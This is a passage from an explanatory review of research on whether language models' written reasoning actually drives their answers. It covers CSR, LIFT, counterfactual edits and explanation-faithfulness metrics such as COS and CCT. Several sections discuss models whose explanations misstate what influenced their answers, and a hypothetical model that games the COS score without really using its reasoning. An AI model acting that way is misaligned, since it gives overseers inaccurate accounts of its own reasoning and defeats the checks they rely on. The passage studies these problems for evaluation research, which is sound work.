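The example of Jessie's crayons is meant to show what a higher COS means in practice. In the edited trace, she spent 4 * 2 = 8 dollars and now has "20 + 8 = 12" dollars. A model with standard training answers 12, as it did before the edit, while a model with CSR answers 28. Shihab and colleagues take this as evidence that the first model ignored its own reasoning and the second followed it.

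The answer of 28 is good evidence that the model read the edited symbol, because 20 + 8 is 28 and the model can't have copied that number from the stated result, which is still 12. An arbitrary switch to 8 or 15 would have been much weaker evidence.

The 12 is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the last step and answered from the question. It may have copied the 12 after the equals sign, as the small models in Garcia's experiments tended to do. Or it may have detected the error in "20 + 8 = 12" and inferred which part was wrong. In the question, Jessie buys something and we have to find what she has left; in the trace, she spends 8 dollars and the stated result is 12. All of this points to subtraction, and only the plus sign points to addition. A teacher who found that line in a pupil's homework would assume that the pupil had written the wrong sign.

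If the aim is to answer the question, 12 is right and 28 is absurd. But 28 has some merit if the aim is to make the model's reasoning useful to readers. When a model writes 20 + 8 and answers 12, the text doesn't show where the 12 came from. If it answers 28 instead, readers can trace the mistake to the plus sign. However, a model that follows its written reasoning will turn some slips into wrong answers that it would otherwise have avoided.

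A better response than either number alone would be to point out that the plus should be a minus and then give the correct answer, 12. But the COS set-up requires the answer straight after the edited trace, which leaves no room for such a remark, and it would count 12 as a failure to flip anyway. A model that repairs every error therefore gets a COS of zero, the same as a model that ignores its explanation.

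For this reason, a higher COS isn't necessarily an improvement. It is an improvement if the model previously ignored its explanations, but if the model was reading them and correcting their errors, CSR has trained it to stop correcting them. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and the untrained models' scores of around 20% on arithmetic could include plenty of both.

### Training on the measure

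A bigger problem is that COS measures nearly the same thing that the CSR loss trains for. The loss rewards a model for changing its answer probabilities after an edit, and COS counts how often the top answer changes after an edit, so the training should raise the score. COS may therefore be a poor measure of models trained this way, because measures tend to stop being good ones once they become targets (Goodhart's law).

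The model with CSR does change its answer after most edits, so its answer on edited text depends on that text. Whether the same holds for unedited text is doubtful. Before CSR, the model has had no special training on edited traces, so its reaction to them is some evidence of how it treats its reasoning in general. After CSR, edited traces are familiar and tied to a known reward, so the model may have learned a habit that applies only to them.

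A model could choose its answer from the question alone and then check the explanation for mistakes, keeping its answer if it finds none and switching to any other answer if it finds one. It would get a perfect COS, and also a perfect SIS, because a rewording contains no mistake. CSR wouldn't reduce its accuracy. Yet on a normal question with a sound explanation, the reasons in the explanation would affect the choice of answer only by being free of mistakes. The CSR loss does not penalize such a model. The equivalent for HellaSwag would be a model that drops ending C whenever a sentence looks out of place, without working out whether B or D now fits better.

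Shihab and colleagues argue mathematically that CSR removes shortcuts of this kind. They assume that the edits leave the shortcut untouched, so the CSR term does not encourage the model to rely on it more. That seems right, but under the same assumption the term does not encourage the model to rely on it less either, and L_task still rewards the shortcut whenever it produces correct answers. They fairly describe their theory as a guide rather than a guarantee.

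One better reply from their experiments is that the model becomes more stable under rewording as well as more sensitive to edits. On HotpotQA, SIS rose from 78.2% to 94.3% for paraphrases, and from 71.4% to 91.8% when the researchers added distracting material. (The later version of the paper expands SIS as "semantic input similarity" but uses it in the same way.) These results count against the worry that CSR makes the model oversensitive, but not against the imaginary model above, which is also fully stable under paraphrase.

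They also tested kinds of edits that weren't in the model's training. After training on swaps of +, −, × and ÷, the model flipped on 71.4% of GSM8K questions when they swapped comparison signs, compared with 12.3% for standard training. For quantifiers such as "all" and "some", the figures were 64.2% and 8.7%. After training on swapped names in HotpotQA, it flipped on 76.8% of questions when they swapped words like "before" and "after", up from 15.6%. So the model learned more than a reaction to particular symbols. But all of these edits break the reasoning, so a general habit of reacting to broken reasoning would carry over from one kind of edit to another.

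CSR training helped less on new datasets. A model trained with CSR on GSM8K reached a COS of only 49.3% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 28.1% for standard training. The gains on four such transfers were between 17 and 21 points, about a third of those on the training tasks. Much of the effect seems to be tied to the dataset, because one would expect a model that had learned to base its answers on written arithmetic to keep most of the gain on other word problems.

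The remaining reply rests on Shihab and colleagues' comparison of their learned editor with one that swaps operators at random. On GSM8K, the random editor brought COS to 61.2% and the learned one to 85.1%, so they argue that the quality of the edits matters and that exposure to altered text isn't enough. But the learned editor is rewarded partly for increasing the divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, which the model is also trained to increase. The editor also learned to work near the end of the trace. In mathematics, 72% of its edits fall in the last 30% of the steps, nearest the final answer, where Garcia found that small models mostly copy. A learned editor may well produce better training examples than a random one, but using one doesn't make the test any more independent of the training.

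Unedited text would provide more persuasive evidence. According to a summary of the paper, a manual audit of such text found that CSR cut the rate of correct answers with unfaithful reasoning by 61–68% compared with standard training. That would count in the method's favor, because the model can't be reacting to edits. But an auditor can catch only some cases. An auditor can see the mismatch if a model writes 20 + 8 and answers 12, but can't tell if a model writes a sound explanation about the dog and picks C because of the word "again".

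The loss gives little reason to expect improvement in that second case. The CSR term compares the model's answers after it reads two finished traces, so it mainly trains how the model reads explanations. It does not reward the model for writing down everything that influenced its answer.

### Replacing a reason with an irrelevant fact

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) trains on edited reasoning without requiring opposites. It replaces a whole step with a largely unrelated factual statement, drawn from a collection of about 250,000 Wikidata facts, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", and 100,000 simple equations. For each step, a program finds the group of facts closest in subject and picks the fact in that group that least resembles the step. The model then rewrites this fact in the style of the original step so that it doesn't stand out too much.

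After the replacement, the model continues the reasoning from that point and the researchers measure how much less likely its original answer has become:

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here q is the question, r the original reasoning, r′ the reasoning with the replaced step and its new continuation, and a the original answer. A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score of 3 means the original answer became about 20 times (e³) less likely. They keep examples with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below that range the model has usually ignored the replaced step or corrected itself, and above it the text is usually incoherent. They then train the model on the continuation but not on the irrelevant fact, so that it learns to build on what is already written without learning to write nonsense.

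For commonsense questions this has an obvious attraction. Nobody has to decide whether the opposite of "trying to avoid a bath" is wanting one or putting up with one. The researcher can take out the sentence about the dog's wishes and put in a fact about dog breeds. But an irrelevant fact doesn't support any particular ending, so there is no new answer to look for. If the model's confidence in C drops, the lost reason may have mattered to it, or the stray fact may just have confused it. CSR at least allows for a result like 28, which is hard to explain as confusion. (The line between the two methods is also less sharp than it sounds, because the rewriting instructions in LIFT ask for content that contradicts the original step.)

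The training had its largest relative effects on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that includes the one about Poseidon and Vulcan. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.72. Replacing a step made the original answer about 7% less likely before training and about half as likely after it. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. Scores for two Qwen3 models also rose, from 0.09 to 0.45 and from 0.03 to 0.58. Scores on GSM8K started higher and increased by half or doubled. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, though Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, which is more than their error margins would explain.

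Swaroop and colleagues address the circularity problem more directly than Shihab and colleagues do. Besides the score they trained on, they used two others. For one, they replaced a step and left the later steps unchanged. For the other, they cut the reasoning off at that step and asked for the answer. Both scores rose for every model and dataset. The cut-off test is more valuable because it inserts no text that a trained model could recognize. It can't replace a test of content, since it removes length along with meaning, but it is better evidence of a general change than anything in the CSR results. Swaroop and colleagues still warn that a model with LIFT training "could appear more faithful than it is" and want human review or some independent check before anyone relies on it in safety-critical work.

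One of their examples raises the issue of 12 and 28 again. The question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. It comes with all the relevant facts, including that funerals are somber and don't usually involve dancing. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B answered that it would be unusual, and replacing any step of its reasoning made no measurable difference. After LIFT, it gave the same answer, but replacing any one of its three steps produced a score of about 3, so the probability of the original answer must have fallen to 5% or less.

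Swaroop and colleagues present this as a success because the answer now depends on the reasoning. But the facts about funerals were still in the question. A person who had read them would not conclude from an irrelevant sentence in someone's notes that happy hardcore was normal at funerals. The original model may have been unfaithful when it kept its answer after the edit, as they suggest, but keeping the answer was also sensible.

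Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with the training weights supports the same conclusion. They normally add the correct answer to some of the training examples to protect accuracy. When they gave those answers no weight, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14, making it the model most responsive to replaced steps, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 39%.

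## What makes a change of meaning a valid counterfactual

A valid semantic counterfactual is an edited text that is coherent, differs from the original in one intended respect and has a known effect on which answer is right. In a multiple-choice question, the new right answer must also be one of the choices. Testing content use requires knowing the right answer after an edit, although CSR and LIFT do not. Without knowing which ending the edited text supports, a researcher who sees the model's answer flip can't tell whether the model followed the new meaning or got confused.

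### What arithmetic gets almost for free

Suppose again that Ann has 12 apples, and an experimenter changes "12 + 5" to "12 − 5". This edit easily meets all four conditions.

1. The edited text has to be coherent, or the model may treat the edit as a typing error and ignore it. "12 − 5" is as well formed as "12 + 5".
2. The text has to differ in one intended respect, or the researcher can't say which difference changed the answer. Swapping the sign leaves the meaning of 12 and 5 alone.
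3. Someone has to know beforehand which answer the edit makes right. A calculator gives 7.
4. The model has to be able to give that answer. A model that writes its own number can write any number.

Even in arithmetic, a change of meaning doesn't always produce a valid counterfactual. If Ann starts with 5 apples and buys 12, the same swap from addition to subtraction leaves her with −7. In a longer calculation, the later lines still use the old result, so the experimenter has to recompute or delete them. But a program can find and fix both problems without knowing anything about the objects being counted.

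### Four edits to the dog and the bucket

The HellaSwag item about the dog can fail any of these conditions. The edits below change its context, because the context determines which ending is right. (For an edit to the explanation, the equivalent is the ending that would be best if the edited reasons were true.)

Changing "outside" to "inside" should not change the answer. The scene is still coherent, the dog still doesn't want a bath, and ending C, in which it gets wet and runs away again, is still the best. A model that keeps C is right, but a model that ignored the changed word would also keep C. The edit may still reasonably make a model a little less confident in C, since the outdoor setting was one reason to reject the bath tub in D.

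Reversing "avoid" is harder. "Seek" is an antonym, but people don't write "trying to seek a bath", so suppose again that the dog is trying to *get* a bath. C is now odd, but none of the others is clearly better. D needs a bath tub that nobody has mentioned, and A and B are as bad as before. Some readers would switch to D, and others would keep C as the least bad ending. A model that keeps C may have ignored the edit, or it may have compared the endings and also found C the least bad.

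Replacing the dog in the context with a cat changes one thing and gives a coherent scene, but it leaves no good ending. A, C and D all mention a dog that is no longer there, and B made little sense to begin with. A model that keeps C may have treated "dog" as a slip, while one that switches to B may have noticed that B is the only ending without the word "dog". Since neither answer is right, we can't learn much from which one the model picks.

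Finally, suppose the dog is running around "dripping wet after a bath" instead of "trying to avoid a bath". A is then the best ending, because a woman who has just bathed a dog might well rinse the bucket and dry the dog's head, though a hair dryer outdoors is a little strange. She has no reason to wet the dog again or to get into a tub with it. Keeping C is therefore a mistake, and evidence that the model didn't account for the change.

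That last edit comes from choosing the ending that should become right and working backward to a context that supports it, not from looking up the opposite of "avoid". It is imperfect because it also removes the information about what the dog thinks of baths.

A perfect reader who saw all four edits might change their answer only once, for a COS of 25%. So before calling a COS such as the pilot's 37.5% low, a researcher needs to know what a perfect reader would score on the same edits.

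### Why a list of antonyms isn't enough

The pilot took its antonyms from WordNet, which avoids the need to consider each item individually. But many words have several senses with different opposites, so a program has to identify the sense before it can pick the antonym. For example, the opposite of "light" is "heavy" for a bucket but "dark" for a room. Many everyday verbs, such as "rinse" and "swim", have no opposite, so the program must skip them or substitute something that is merely different.

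Even a correct antonym can contradict the sentences around it. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an item that begins "A lady walks to a barbell. She bends down and grabs the pole." In the correct ending, she lifts the weight over her head. If "grabs" becomes "releases", she lets go of a bar she has only just reached. The edited sentence makes sense by itself, so a program that checks one sentence at a time would accept it.

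Nonsensical edits account for 19.3% of CSR's failures. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), the later version of the CSR paper, proposes fixes such as measuring whether the edited text is still coherent and having people review it. These fixes helped in 61% of the cases where the researchers tried them.

Replacing a word with its antonym can produce a valid counterfactual for some questions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make small edits to a text so as to reverse their own predictions. For film reviews, replacing words that express an opinion was often enough. For inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, the models often had to change people, actions or relations.

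This makes sense because reviews range from bad to good, and English has plenty of words for both ends. HellaSwag has no such scale, so it is probably closer to the inference questions. Kalyvas and colleagues also warn that their two-label tasks limit what they can conclude about multiple choice. HellaSwag has four answers, so an edit that rules out one ending still leaves three, whereas a review that stops being positive has only one other label to take.

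### Unusual scenes and impossible worlds

Edits also differ in how far they depart from ordinary life. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A hypothetical one contradicts the scenario but could easily happen, as in asking what would have happened if a bird that flew over a bridge had hit it. An anti-factual one contradicts how the world works, as in "If cats were vegetarians, cats would love cabbages."

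A dog that wants a bath is a hypothetical case, in which the model can apply everything it has learned about dogs to a less common one. Roewer-Després and colleagues worry that models can answer hypothetical questions from memory, because their training text describes many similar scenes. This is less of a problem for a test of content use, because a model that has memorized how eager dogs behave still has to use the text to determine that this dog is eager.

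An anti-factual edit might state that water makes dogs dry. The model then has to follow the text rather than what it learned in training. If it keeps its usual answer, it may have ignored the edit, or it may have processed the edit without treating it as true. The experimenter also has to decide how far the change extends, such as whether baths and towels still serve their usual purposes.

ACCORD avoids that problem by allowing only a few relations, such as "is a part of", "appears near" and "causes", and a fixed set of ways to combine them. It starts from CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice dataset. One question is "Where is the first place someone leaving the planet ends up?", and the usual answer is outer space. ACCORD adds two suppositions for each choice. For outer space, it supposes that outer space is part of a watch and that the watch appears near the planet. For "pay debts",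 another choice, it supposes that "pay debts" is part of a forest and that the forest does not appear near the planet.

A reader who accepts all this, and who knows that a part is wherever its whole is, can infer that outer space is near the planet and "pay debts" isn't. Moving the "not" from the forest to the watch makes "pay debts" the right answer. Almost nothing else in the text changes, and the new answer is among the choices. The rules also exclude combinations that don't support any conclusion. For example, something near a cause need not be near its effect.

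Roewer-Després and colleagues turned 74 questions into 2,864 sets of suppositions, with chains of one to five steps. They tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. All three did significantly better when the suppositions supported the usual answer than when they supported another one (the anti-factual versions). As the chains got longer, accuracy on the anti-factual versions fell below random guessing, so the models were probably drawn to the usual answer.

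That is good evidence that prior knowledge can override a text, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the text, because accuracy also fell with longer chains when the suppositions supported the usual answer. A model may fall back on prior knowledge after failing to follow a five-step argument.

ACCORD's precision also has drawbacks. Roewer-Després and colleagues concede that the language is stilted and that the items look like logic puzzles. They didn't have people check the items, and they expect that crowd workers with limited time would do quite poorly on them. The correct answers follow from the rules, whereas HellaSwag relies on most people finding the answers obvious. Even with these rules, they couldn't write a suitable template for two of the sampled questions.

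### Putting "not" in the right place

Formal logic offers a simpler way to determine the new answer. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) start with yes-or-no questions about short texts, each of which corresponds to a logical formula. They negate part of the formula using rules that ensure the correct answer reverses, then add the negation to the wording by hand.

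The position of the negation matters. Suppose a text states that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and the question is whether Socrates is mortal. Negating the whole first premise gives "not all men are mortal", which leaves open whether Socrates is mortal. Hoppe and colleagues instead negate the term inside the premise, which gives "all men are immortal". It then follows that Socrates is immortal, so the answer changes from yes to no. Edits of this kind affected every method they tested, including those that translate the text into logic and pass it to a theorem prover.

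To apply this to the dog example, someone would have to write a premise such as "a dog that dislikes baths runs away when it gets wet". Changing the end to "stays put when it gets wet" reverses the answer to "Will the dog run away again?", but it doesn't determine which of A, B or D is correct. The person who wrote the premise has also already done the commonsense reasoning, so the model only has to make a simple logical inference.

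### Edits that a model writes

Since rules work poorly on ordinary prose, several teams have a language model write the edits. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, asked GPT-4 to rewrite commonsense questions so that a different choice would be correct. This is the right aim, and the edit with the wet dog was made this way. But the new answer is only as reliable as the model that wrote the question. Roewer-Després and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Monea and colleagues in which only about a quarter of model-written counterfactuals were of high quality.

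Yeo and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to reword explanations and to insert mistakes into them. They kept a rewording only if the answer stayed the same, and a mistake only if the answer changed. This check prevents some errors, but it selects edits by the effect that the test is meant to measure. It discards mistakes that should have changed the answer but didn't, which are the cases a researcher would want to see.

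*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) defines an edit as valid if it makes the model under study give the target label, so the definition itself selects edits by their effect on the model. Their program edits a text, tests it on the model and tries again, with feedback, until the model gives that label. With written feedback, at least 98% of edited film reviews flipped the label, compared with 57% to 64% of edited premises in an inference dataset.

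Defining a valid counterfactual as an edit that flips the model's prediction is sensible for finding out what sways a classifier. It doesn't work for testing whether a model uses the content of its explanations, because every valid edit flips the prediction by definition. The edit may also fool the model without changing which label is right.

CSR's learned editor has a similar limitation, since part of its reward depends on how much an edit changes the model's answer. The verifier doesn't fix this, because it checks only that the edit breaks the reasoning. On ROCStories, the dataset of everyday stories, it checks for violations of narrative coherence. An edit can therefore pass by making the story incoherent, whereas a valid counterfactual must keep the story coherent and establish a new right answer.

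### How often the edited word matters

An edit can also fail because the word it changes doesn't affect the answer. Akter and colleagues annotated 200 reasoning traces from each of several datasets to see how often their operators affected the answer. In GSM8K, 85.2% did. A separate breakdown covers a wider range of text, including open narrative.

| Kind of text | Operators that matter | Operators that don't | Operators missed |
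|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 94.2% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Multi-step math | 87.6% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 78.3% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Clinical text | 65.1% | 24.6% | 10.3% |
| Open narrative | 52.4% | 31.8% | 15.8% |

Each row adds up to 100% and includes operators that the method failed to find. Of the words it did pick in open narrative, about 62% mattered (52.4 out of 84.2). A perfect reader would have no reason to change its answer when an edit changes one of the other 38%. Even changing a word that matters may leave the same ending as the best answer, as perhaps happens with "avoid", so even a perfect reader's COS on stories would probably be well below 62%.

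These figures are best treated as rough, because the first four percentages in the second column also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for four kinds of synthetic arithmetic problem, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The overall decline is still plausible, since it is easier to tell which symbols matter in a sum than which words matter in a story.

For HellaSwag, searching for patterns picked out relevant words 74.1% of the time, and the learned method did so 69.8% of the time. Both are below 78%, the point at which, according to Akter and colleagues' analysis, altering operators stops having a clear advantage over older tests that simply delete words. Akter and colleagues list the hand-defined operators as 100% precise, but presumably only because the other two methods are judged against them.

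### Seven variants of one question

HellaSwag-Pro is the most relevant of these efforts because Li and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag items and had people check the results. They took 1,600 questions, in English and in Chinese, and made seven variants of each, 11,200 in all. The table shows how the question about the woman with the barbell changes.

| Variant | What changes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
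| Problem restatement | The context and correct ending get new wording | The same ending, reworded |
| Reverse conversion | The question gives the ending and asks what came before | The original context |
| Causal inference | The question asks why she lifts the weight | She is exercising |
| Sentence ordering | The sentences are out of order | The original order |
| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind about lifting the barbell | "swings and lands in her arms" |
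| Negative transformation | The question asks what she "will not" do | "swings and lands in her arms" |
| Critical testing | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout | None of the four endings |

Problem restatement changes only the wording, so it is useful as a paraphrase. Reverse conversion, causal inference and sentence ordering produce questions with definite answers, but these are new questions about the same scene. The remaining three perturbations change the meaning and determine a new correct answer. Critical testing also covers the cat example, because a model can choose "none of the above" when no ending fits.

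Alibaba's Qwen-Max wrote the variants, often badly. Some had several correct answers, and the contexts were often unusable, especially those for scenario refinement. Human annotators reviewed 24,260 variants and kept fewer than half. Li and colleagues then checked 100 of the variants that were kept and found that 95 followed the guidelines.

In English, people scored 95.6% on the original questions and 96.0% on the variants, so the variants were no harder for them. GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 70.2%. Qwen2.5-72B, the best open model on the English variants, fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Across all 41 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, accuracy on negative transformation averaged 9%, far below chance. For almost all the models, negative transformation and scenario refinement together caused more than half of the total drop in accuracy.

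The barbell example raises doubts about both of the hardest variants, so failures on them may not show that these models ignore their input. In scenario refinement, the woman decides not to lift the barbell, and the supposedly correct ending is that she "swings and lands in her arms", which is hard to interpret. Most readers would surely prefer another of the endings, "pulls the barbell forward".

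In negative transformation, the grammar favors the wrong answers. "The lady will not swings and lands in her arms" is ungrammatical, while two of the wrong endings, such as "bend her knees and lift the barbell", fit after "will not". Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each ending, so grammar alone could lead those models to choose a wrong one. English speakers also tend to use "will not" to deny something a listener might expect, so they would have little reason to say that a woman at a barbell will not swing and land in her own arms, which nobody expects.

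The human scores suggest that most of the 11,200 variants are fine, and one bad example doesn't discredit the whole set. But the annotators could see the intended answer while they judged each variant, which makes it easier to accept a poor one. For the independent check, three people answered 400 questions, including the originals.

### A definition or an agreement

Some would object that this effort is misguided because no general definition of a valid change exists for open text. The rules of arithmetic determine what follows from a minus sign, but what follows from a dog's wish for a bath depends on the tub, the weather, the woman's patience and anything else a reader thinks of. Roewer-Després and colleagues call the logic behind commonsense reasoning "vague and ill-defined", and Akter and colleagues admit that defining operators will be "a central challenge" in more open-ended domains.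 No edit strictly meets even the requirement to change only one thing. If the dog now wants a bath, its reason for running around is also different, although no word in that part of the sentence has changed.

People agree on HellaSwag's labels, and researchers have used them for years without a definition of a right answer or a theory of what makes an ending plausible. The same standard could work for edited items. A researcher can show several people the new context and the four endings, without the original or the intended answer, and record which ending they choose. If nine out of ten pick A for the wet dog, the edit has a known effect. If they split between C and D for the dog that wants a bath, the researcher can drop the item or check whether the model's probabilities are split similarly.

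This reply seems right for a test, which needs only a few hundred good items. But it restricts the results to changes that most people find clear, and agreement about the ending doesn't guarantee that the edit left the wording and style unchanged. It also helps little with a training method like CSR, where every example needs a new edit and it is impractical to have ten people judge each one.

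## Editing the question and checking the explanation

The HellaSwag pilot edited the context, so the model's answers could change even if it didn't use an explanation. Shihab and colleagues still describe the result as a gain in faithfulness. Editing the context can show whether a model uses the question, but it provides evidence about the explanation only if the experimenter also checks or changes the explanation.

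### Two models with the same score

An invented item has the context "A man enters his house with two bags of groceries. He". Two of its four endings are (A) "puts the bags on the kitchen counter" and (B) "loads the bags into his car". A is clearly better, but B becomes better if an experimenter changes "enters" to "exits".

Two models can get the same COS even if only one uses the content of its explanation. Suppose the first picks the ending that its explanation supports, while the second writes equally good explanations but picks its ending from the context alone. With "enters", both write that the man has brought his shopping home and choose A. With "exits", both write that he is taking the bags somewhere else and choose B.

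To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to pair a context with an explanation written for the other context.

| Context | Explanation | Model that uses its explanation | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "enters" | He has brought the shopping home | A | A |
| "exits" | He is taking the shopping away | B | B |
| "exits" | He has brought the shopping home | A | B |
| "enters" | He is taking the shopping away | B | A |

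Editing the context alone gives only the first two rows, where the models behave identically. The flips that CSR added in the pilot may therefore mean that the trained model is more sensitive to verbs in the question, which would be a useful improvement but different from using the content of its explanations.

If the answer doesn't change after the edit, the new explanation may be more informative than the answer. For example, if a model writes that the man is leaving with his shopping but still chooses the kitchen counter, its explanation reflects the edit and conflicts with its answer, so the answer probably didn't come from the explanation. A COS computed from the answers alone would not detect this conflict.

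A test can include the explanation by checking its steps. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Esther finds a closed paper bag that contains sweets but is labelled "vegetables", and the model has to work out what she thinks is inside. They changed such stories in up to ten ways, for example by making the container transparent. For each version, they wrote down what the character should believe after every sentence. They measured how strongly correct reasoning correlated with correct answers, and took a correlation of at least 0.4 as a sign of faithfulness.

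This is more informative than accuracy alone, but it doesn't distinguish between the two imagined models. Even a model that ignores its reasoning tends to produce both good reasoning and a good answer when the story is easy.

### Does the explanation mention the edit?

A more common check is whether the new explanation mentions what the experimenter changed. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this as the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word or short phrase into the question and look for cases where the model's answer changes. If the explanation for the new answer doesn't mention the insertion, they count it as unfaithful, because it leaves out something that changed the answer.

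One of their examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neither" and gives a reasonable explanation, "Not all men are tall."

The researchers then insert "blue", which makes the second sentence "A tall person in a blue suit." The model now answers that the sentences contradict each other. This is correct, since the suit is black, but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it is false as a general claim and doesn't mention the color, which is the only thing that changed.

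This test avoids much of the difficulty of building a valid semantic counterfactual. Researchers don't need to know which answer is right after the insertion, only whether the model's answer changed. They can also try many words per item. Atanasova and colleagues trained an editor to propose insertions, and also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the random method but has GPT choose the words to keep the edited text coherent.

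With both kinds of insertion, Atanasova and colleagues found a word that changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation for 31–37% of e-SNLI items. The figure was 43–52% for ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, and 49–59% for CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with three choices. The researchers tested versions of T5-base, a small model even then, and warn that these aren't overall rates of unfaithfulness. A longer search could find more such words, and the test covers only reasons they inserted.

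An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, for example by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence. In that case, it's less obvious that a faithful explanation should mention the word. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not investigate them.

A researcher could add the same check to the HellaSwag pilot by asking whether the new explanation reflects the change from "enters" to "exits". The check would need to count paraphrases such as "leaves" or "is on his way out" as well as the exact word. Atanasova and colleagues searched only for exact words after checking 800 cases by hand and finding no paraphrases, but larger models rephrase more freely.

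### Why the size of the shift matters

A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by copying the whole question into its explanation. The copy would include "blue", along with every word that had no effect on the answer. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

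Because they also object to counting only changes in the top answer, they measure how far all the answer probabilities move, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(y) − P′(y)|

P(y) is the probability of answer y before the insertion, and P′(y) is its probability afterwards. With two possible answers, the shift from 49% to 51% in their earlier example gives a distance of 0.02, and the shift from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. The distance can't exceed 1, so unlike the divergence in CSR, it can't give extreme weight to changes in very small probabilities.

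In one example, a description says that three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to decide whether "The horses are scrawny" follows. Meta's Llama 2 70B first writes that the horses may or may not be scrawny. The researchers then insert "joyous" before "horses" in the description. The model's answer probabilities move by 0.7, and its new explanation is "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The explanation mentions the word that affected the answer, even though joy is poor evidence of a horse's weight.

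The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) repeats this for many insertions and computes

CCT = corr(M, TVD)

where M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. A positive score means that the explanations tend to mention the words that had larger effects. A score of zero means that a mention tells the reader nothing about a word's influence. If a model always copies the question, M never varies and there is nothing to correlate.

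The two tests can give quite different impressions. These are the results for Llama 2 70B.

| Dataset | Answer-changing words not mentioned, answer first | CCT, answer first | CCT, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The explanations for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five choices, score best on the original test because they omit the fewest answer-changing words. But they have the lowest correlation of the three datasets, because they repeat much of the question and mention words with little effect almost as often as words that change the answer. ComVE's explanations omit far more answer-changing words, but the words they do mention are a better guide to which ones affected the answer.

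### 62 models on commonsense tasks

The same four researchers later ran a much larger comparison in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). They tested 62 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families including Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. The models came in 31 pairs, each with a pretrained model and a version trained to follow instructions. The datasets were again e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE.

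Random insertions tend to produce odd sentences, so the researchers had a large Qwen model rate them and kept only the most natural 5%. They used 20,000 insertions per dataset. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the researchers varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. For the instruction-tuned models, they also varied the requested length of the explanation, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

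They introduced a simpler score, the phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with whether the top answer changed. This brings back the yes-or-no measure of influence that they had criticized a year earlier, but it doesn't need answer probabilities, which companies don't always make available. The simpler score also loses little information, because large shifts that leave the top answer unchanged were fairly rare. Across all the settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test explained only 6%. So the correction for indiscriminate mentions seems to matter much more than the exact size of each shift, at least for averages over thousands of insertions. The probabilities are still useful for judging a single item.

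Larger models generally did better. Among the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the larger models mentioned more of the words that changed their answers and fewer of the words that didn't. The earlier results for Llama 2 were similar. When the models answered before explaining, the correlation on e-SNLI was 0.245 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.411 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Instruction tuning had no such consistent effect. Instruction-tuned models scored best on ECQA, but pretrained models scored best on e-SNLI. Siegel and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the length of the explanations. Pretrained models imitate the human-written explanations in their prompts, which are long in ECQA and short in e-SNLI and ComVE. Instruction-tuned models are less sensitive to those examples, so they write less than pretrained models on ECQA and more on the other two datasets.

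An invented case shows what length does to the scores. Suppose that 100 inserted words change a model's answer and 900 do not.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words mentioned | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other words mentioned | 45 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Score on the original test | 40% | 80% |
| phi-CCT | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The long explanations score twice as high on the original test. Their phi-CCT is lower because they also mention eight times as many words that made no difference to the answer. Of the words mentioned in short explanations, 47% changed the answer (40 out of 85), compared with 18% in long ones (80 out of 440).

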